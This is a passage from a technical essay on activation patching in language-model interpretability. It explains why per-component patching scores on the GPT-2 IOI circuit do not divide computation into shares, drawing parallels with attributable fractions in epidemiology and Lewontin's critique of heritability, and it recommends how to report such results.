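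Vaidvanathan and colleagues combine the two directions by writing a joint noising effect as the sum of three terms: the denoising effects, each component's interaction with the rest of the model, and the interactions among the patched components. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the sum is 3.51 + 2.15 − 0.91 = 4.75 logits. They argue that interactions should be studied for what they reveal, as epidemiologists do, rather than removed as a nuisance.

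Interaction indices limit the number of entries. The Shapley–Taylor index of order 2, for example, has one entry for each component's effect on its own and one for each pair. It divides each larger interaction equally among the pairs it contains, so an interaction among three components is split among three pairs. The entries sum to the joint effect, but larger interactions are still split equally, among pairs instead of single components.

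Butler and colleagues developed a way to estimate interactions that takes less computation and applied it to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They set the outputs of different subsets of heads to zero, trained a model based on decision trees to predict the resulting accuracy on history questions, and extracted the interactions from that model. They did this separately for three early, three middle and three late layers, with 96 heads in each group.

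In the deeper layers, interactions accounted for much more of the variation in accuracy, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. Heads in the same layer don't feed into one another, so double counting along a chain can't explain their interactions. The metric may explain part of them, because accuracy, like the rank of an answer, can make additive effects on the logits look like interactions.

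The interactions were nevertheless useful for choosing which heads to remove. Butler and colleagues compared their method, which takes interactions into account, with a linear model that gives each head a single score and with the best of 5,000 random choices. The heads their method kept gave higher accuracy on new questions than either alternative.

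## What may a patching score be said to show?

A patching score shows that replacing a particular component's output moved a particular metric by some fraction of its gap between two sets of prompts. It doesn't show how much of the computation the component performs, even when the scores sum to 100 percent, because the 100 percent is only a difference between two outputs.

### Work that both prompts require

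Suppose components A and B each output 1 or 0, and the model multiplies their outputs, so it needs both components. On the clean prompt, both output 1. The scores depend on which component outputs 0 on the corrupted prompt.

| Component that outputs 0 in the corrupted run | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A only, either direction | 100% | 0% |
| B only, either direction | 0% | 100% |
| Both, denoising | 0% | 0% |
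| Both, noising | 100% | 100% |

In the first two rows, the scores pass every test of additivity. They sum to 100 percent, patching both components together closes the gap, and denoising agrees with noising. Yet all the credit moves from A to B when the researcher picks another corrupted prompt, although the model and its clean run stay the same. (The last two rows are the AND gate from the earlier section.)

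Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe yellow shanks (lower legs) in fowl on two farms. Certain strains develop the trait if they eat yellow corn. One farmer feeds yellow corn to several strains and sees yellow shanks in only one, so the trait seems genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, so the trait seems to come from the diet. Every bird with yellow shanks on either farm needed both the genes and the corn. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to assign a share of the causation to each.

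Heritability, which supposedly measures what fraction of a disease is inherited, has a similar limitation. Genes that everyone in a population shares contribute nothing to it, even if the disease cannot occur without them. Likewise, a component that does the same necessary work on both prompts gets a patching score of 0, because patching it changes nothing.

Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an advantage, because a researcher can hold most of the computation constant and study one piece of it. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", they suggest patching from an Italian translation to find where the model represents the language, and from "The Louvre is in" to find where it represents the landmark. Patching between a prompt about the Colosseum's city and one about its country shows what determines which fact the model recalls. A component could score close to 100 percent in one of these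 experiments and 0 in the other two.

### Five ways to corrupt one sentence

Heimersheim and Nanda list several corruptions of the sentence "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The table shows one example of each.

| Change | Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Replace names but keep the structure | Alice and Bob, then Alice | Where the model represents the names |
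| Repeat the other name | John and Mary, then Mary | The indirect object's name and position |
| Swap the names throughout | Mary and John, then Mary | The indirect object's name but not its position |
| Replace a name so that none repeats | John and Mary, then Alice | Specifics of the IOI task, such as the repetition itself |
| Use three different new names | Alice and Bob, then Charlie | All the relevant components |

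(Heimersheim and Nanda describe the third change as moving the names without changing their roles. Their example does the reverse, and their description of what it traces fits the example.)

The choice between the second and third rows can determine whether patching detects a head. A head might signal only whether the repeated name came first or second. In the original sentence, the repeated name, John, comes first. In the second row the repeated name comes second, so the head's output changes and patching can detect the head. The head scores 0 in the third row because the repeated name comes first again and the output stays the same.

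Induction head 5.5 is a real example. Its noising rank falls from second to below 26th when the corrupted prompt swaps the names instead of using three unrelated ones. So the claim that head 5.5 accounts for 29 percent of the gap is incomplete without a description of the corrupted prompts. Even in the last row, "all the relevant components" means only the components that handle the names, because the model still processes the rest of the sentence in both runs.

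### Damage that looks like recovery

A patch that merely damages the model can also score well, as noted earlier. The table compares such a patch with one that restores part of the signal, when the logit difference is −3 in the corrupted run and +3 in the clean run:

| Run | Probability of Mary | Probability of John | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | 3% | 60% | −3 | 0% |
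| Patch that damages the model | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 | 50% |
| Patch that restores some of the signal | 30% | 30% | 0 | 50% |
| Clean | 60% | 3% | +3 | 100% |

The damaging patch makes the right answer thirty times less probable, while the restoring patch makes it ten times more probable. A score based on the log probability of "Mary" would clearly separate them, giving −114 percent for the damaging patch and 77 percent for the restoring one. Heimersheim and Nanda list false positives from a broken model as a weakness of the logit difference but not of log probability. Log probability has other weaknesses, such as rising when a patch makes all names more likely, so they advise computing several metrics, which takes little extra work once the patched run exists.

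Corrupted prompts with three unrelated names reduce this problem for denoising. Little in these prompts favors Mary or John, so the logit difference starts near 0, and a patch that destroys information leaves it near 0. In noising, the same prompts make the problem worse. If the clean run has a logit difference of 3 and the corrupted run has 0, any patch that destroys the clean run's information about the names scores 100 percent, the same as a patch to the component that carries that information.

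### Fractions of disease that exceed 100 percent

Epidemiologists had the same difficulty dividing diseases among their causes. Rothman and Greenland define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and call each member of the set a component cause. A lamp, for example, lights up only if it has power, good wiring, a working bulb and the switch in the right position. Since a case of disease usually needs several component causes, removing any one of them would have prevented it.

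They illustrate the result with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer per 100,000 person-years. The rate is 1 in people who neither smoke nor drink alcohol, 3 in those who only drink, 4 in those who only smoke and 12 in those who do both. If people in the last group had not smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75 percent. By the same reasoning, alcohol accounts for 8 of 12, or 67 percent. The two figures sum to 142 percent because both include the cases caused by smoking and alcohol acting together.

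We can turn these rates into patching scores by treating the group with neither habit as the corrupted run and the group with both as the clean run, which gives a gap of 11.

| Score | Smoking | Alcohol | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | 27% | 18% | 45% |
| Noising | 82% | 73% | 155% |
| Either direction, using the logarithm of the rate | 56% | 44% | 100% |

The last row, which uses logarithms, sums to 100 percent because smoking multiplies the rate by 4 and alcohol multiplies it by 3, whether or not the other is present. But if neither habit ever prevents this cancer, at least 6 of every 12 cases in people with both habits required both habits, since 12 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 6. So the 56 and 44 percent, which are shares of the logarithm of a rate ratio, don't divide the cases into those due to smoking and those due to alcohol.

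Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute over an unpublished 1970s paper from the US National Institutes of Health, which proposed that as much as 40 percent of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40 percent was left. Rothman and Greenland call this rebuttal fallacious because the same case of cancer can have both smoking and a workplace exposure among its causes, so the sum of such fractions "has no upper limit".

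Researchers can make the same mistake by treating the unexplained remainder as a measure of what they don't know. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how reports that the major known risk factors account for about 25 percent of breast cancer led people to infer that 75 percent is not understood. Likewise, when the scores of the tested heads sum to 90 percent, the scores of the untested heads can still sum to more than 10 percent.

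### The proportion mediated

Researchers in medicine and psychology often report a "proportion mediated", which is the indirect effect through a mediator divided by the total effect. A normalized patching score is the same ratio. The proportion mediated can also fall below 0 or exceed 1, such as when an exposure helps by one route and harms by another. For example, walking to work provides exercise but can increase exposure to polluted air.

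*Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, a review of published analyses, found that more than a third of the studies it covered reported the proportion mediated. The review cautions that this proportion has no meaningful interpretation below 0 or above 1, is unstable with fewer than 500 participants, and can be large when the effects themselves are too small to matter. Reporting the indirect effect with a confidence interval is enough in these cases, according to the review. The software package *manymome* computes the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign.

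*Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* (2026) shows how unstable a ratio can be when its denominator is small. For one liver enzyme, the study estimated that 38.1 percent of an effect passed through the mediator, with a 95 percent interval from −65.6 to 77.1 percent. The estimated indirect effect was −0.0033 and the total effect −0.0019, so dividing the first by the second gives 174 percent. The study got 38.1 percent by computing the ratio separately for each of many simulated draws and then summarising the ratios. The same disagreement arises in patching between a mean of ratios over prompt pairs and a ratio of means.

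Even a stable proportion between 0 and 1 does not predict what would happen if the mediator were blocked. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* points out that a pure indirect effect equal to 50 percent of the total effect does not imply that blocking the mediator would prevent 50 percent of the outcomes caused by the exposure. Head 9.9 is an extreme case of this in patching. Its denoising score is 70 percent, but corrupting it removes only 8 percent of the gap.

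### Lewontin's bricks and mortar

A more general argument against such divisions comes from genetics. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an article first published in 1974, compares two ways of building a wall. If two men both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But when one man prepares the mortar and the other does the bricklaying, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks makes no sense. Lewontin argues that one can assign quantities to the causes of an event only if the causes act independently. (Shapley values do assign numbers to interacting causes, but only by adopting a rule for splitting the interaction.)

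Geneticists tried to get around this by asking how much of the variation in height within a population goes with variation in genes, rather than how much of a person's height comes from genes. Lewontin objects that they had replaced what they wanted to explain with something else, almost without noticing. Researchers make a similar replacement when they want to know how a model produces an answer but instead divide up the difference between two answers.

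A patching score can be 0 because the component has little or no effect on the measured output, or because its activations are the same in both runs. Lewontin describes a similar ambiguity in genetics. Genetic variance can be small because the genes have little effect on the trait or because everyone in the population carries the same versions of them, and he notes that the analysis of variance cannot distinguish these cases. In patching, a researcher often can distinguish them by comparing the component's activations in the two runs. If they are identical, the patch changed nothing and did not test the component.

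Lewontin says the analysis describes how the causes work only if genes have the same effect in every environment and environments have the same effect on every genotype. He warns against inferring this from a small measured interaction, because a population usually lives in a narrow range of environments and the interaction may be much larger outside it. The same caution applies to IOI prompts with swapped names, where noising and denoising nearly agree, because the agreement disappears when the corrupted prompts contain unrelated names.

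Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction instead of shares. This is a table of the trait that results from each combination of genotype and environment. Nobody can fill in this table for complex human traits, because a person with a given genotype cannot grow up in several environments. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can run the same network with any combination of clean and corrupted components, and they can publish every output for a small set of components.

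### What the scores are good for

Single-component scores are a quick way to find candidates for closer study. Patching each head of GPT-2 small takes 144 runs per prompt pair, while patching every pair of heads takes another 10,296. A head that scores 70 percent deserves attention whether or not the 70 percent is a share of anything. Heimersheim and Nanda call this first search for candidates exploratory patching. They suggest starting with large units, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, then moving to smaller ones, and then using path patching to see which components feed into which. They recommend small prompt changes for exploratory patching, which also make denoising more sensitive and reduce noising's tendency to react to too much.

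Percentages are also useful for comparing circuits on the same prompts with the same metric. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it more impressive to recover 80 percent of the performance with 1 percent of the components than 90 percent with 10 percent. This comparison requires a common denominator, but the scores of separate components don't have to add up.

If the patch did not simply damage the model, a high denoising score can support the causal claim that the component is partly sufficient for the behavior on the chosen prompts. A high noising score can support the claim that it is partly necessary. Low scores support much weaker conclusions, because a backup may have replaced the component or another necessary input may have been missing. To confirm that a proposed circuit is complete, Heimersheim and Nanda would noise everything outside it at once, using prompts that vary everything the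 circuit is supposed to handle.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues go further and treat the interactions as results in themselves. They call an interaction a diagnostic, since a large one indicates that a component's measured importance depends on the prompts, or that ranking components one at a time will miss part of the mechanism. They also suggest measuring interactions between two mechanisms that share no components, to see whether and how they affect each other.

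This seems a better use of the data than removing the interaction, because ranking by denoising effects alone drops most of the heads that detect the repeated name. But interactions are also hard to interpret. The heads that detect repetition and the negative name movers all have positive interactions with the rest of the model, despite their very different roles. Only the opposite signs of their interactions with the S-inhibition heads distinguish them. Vaidvanathan and colleagues could interpret these signs because Wang and colleagues had already grouped the heads by function. They caution that the components of other models, or those used in other tasks, may not form such distinct groups, and that researchers who measure interactions would still need to search through combinations of components.

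### Overclaims and supported wordings

The table applies these limits to results for the IOI circuit. All percentages come from the measurements Vaidvanathan and colleagues made with three unrelated names in the corrupted prompts, and a full statement of each result would include that condition.

| Result | Overclaim | Supported wording |
|---|---|---|
| Head 9.9 has a denoising score of 70% | Head 9.9 does 70% of the task | Restoring only head 9.9 raises the mean logit difference by 70% of the gap |
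| Head 9.9 has a noising score of 8% | Head 9.9 hardly matters | Corrupting only head 9.9 removes 8% of the gap while later components can still respond |
| Head 5.5 has a denoising score below 1% | Head 5.5 plays no part in the task | Restoring only head 5.5 has almost no effect, but corrupting it in the clean run removes 29% of the gap |
| The denoising scores of 26 heads sum to 95% | The circuit explains 95% of the behaviour | The separate effects sum to 95% of the gap, and the circuit preserves 61% when the other 118 heads are corrupt |
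| Noising the 26 heads together scores 129% | The circuit does more than the whole task | Corrupting these 26 heads lowers the logit difference more than corrupting all 144 |
| A head scores 0 in both directions | The model does not use this head | Patching this head alone has no average effect for these prompts |

### What to report

Papers should report the raw effects and the total gap alongside every percentage. Readers can then see whether a large score comes from a large effect or a small gap, and whether two scores have the same denominator.

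*Attributing the burden of cancer at work* shows with an example how different denominators distort a sum. One exposure doubles the risk for 20 percent of the population, and another triples it for a different 30 percent. Calculated separately, the exposures account for 16.7 and 37.5 percent of cases, or 54.2 percent in total, but removing both would prevent only 44.4 percent. Each separate calculation leaves out the cases that the other exposure causes, so it divides by too small a number. With all the cases in the denominator, the figures are 11.1 and 33.3 percent, which add up to 44.4 percent.

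A report should also give scores for both patching directions, and the joint effect of any set of components whose scores it adds up. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, consider it essential in epidemiology to present both separate and joint effects. In their example, 35 of 1,000 people who smoke and work with asbestos get lung cancer. Removing smoking would prevent 30 of these cases (86 percent), and removing asbestos would prevent 25 (71 percent, though their text gives 61, apparently an arithmetic slip). Readers who see only the two percentages cannot tell that 21 of the cases needed both exposures.

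A report of this kind could describe S-inhibition head 8.6 and induction head 5.5 as follows. On 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names and a mean gap of 3.68 logits, noising head 8.6 lowered the logit difference by 1.214 and noising head 5.5 lowered it by 1.082. Noising both lowered it by 1.793, less than the 2.296 obtained by adding the separate effects. Denoising either head alone changed the logit difference by about 0.02. A complete report would also include the effect of denoising both heads together, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues do not give.

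A report should leave scores above 100 percent or below 0 unclipped, since they are evidence of opposing components, interactions or a small gap between the clean and corrupted runs. It should also give the logits or log probabilities of the two answers separately, so that readers can spot patches that only do damage. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping all results in one large table, with a row for each patching experiment and a column for each metric.

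Finally, a report needs to include the spread of scores across prompts as well as a confidence interval for the mean. The interval narrows as the researcher adds prompts, even if scores differ widely between them. Pearce and Greenland show how an average can hide such differences, using a group of two people. One falls ill after either of two exposures, and the other only after both. Each exposure alone makes half the group ill and the two together make everyone ill, so the effects look exactly additive. The same could happen with two prompt pairs if two components worked as an OR gate on one prompt pair and as an AND gate on the other. Each component's score would average 50 percent in both patching directions and the joint effect would be 100 percent, although the effects are not additive on either prompt pair.
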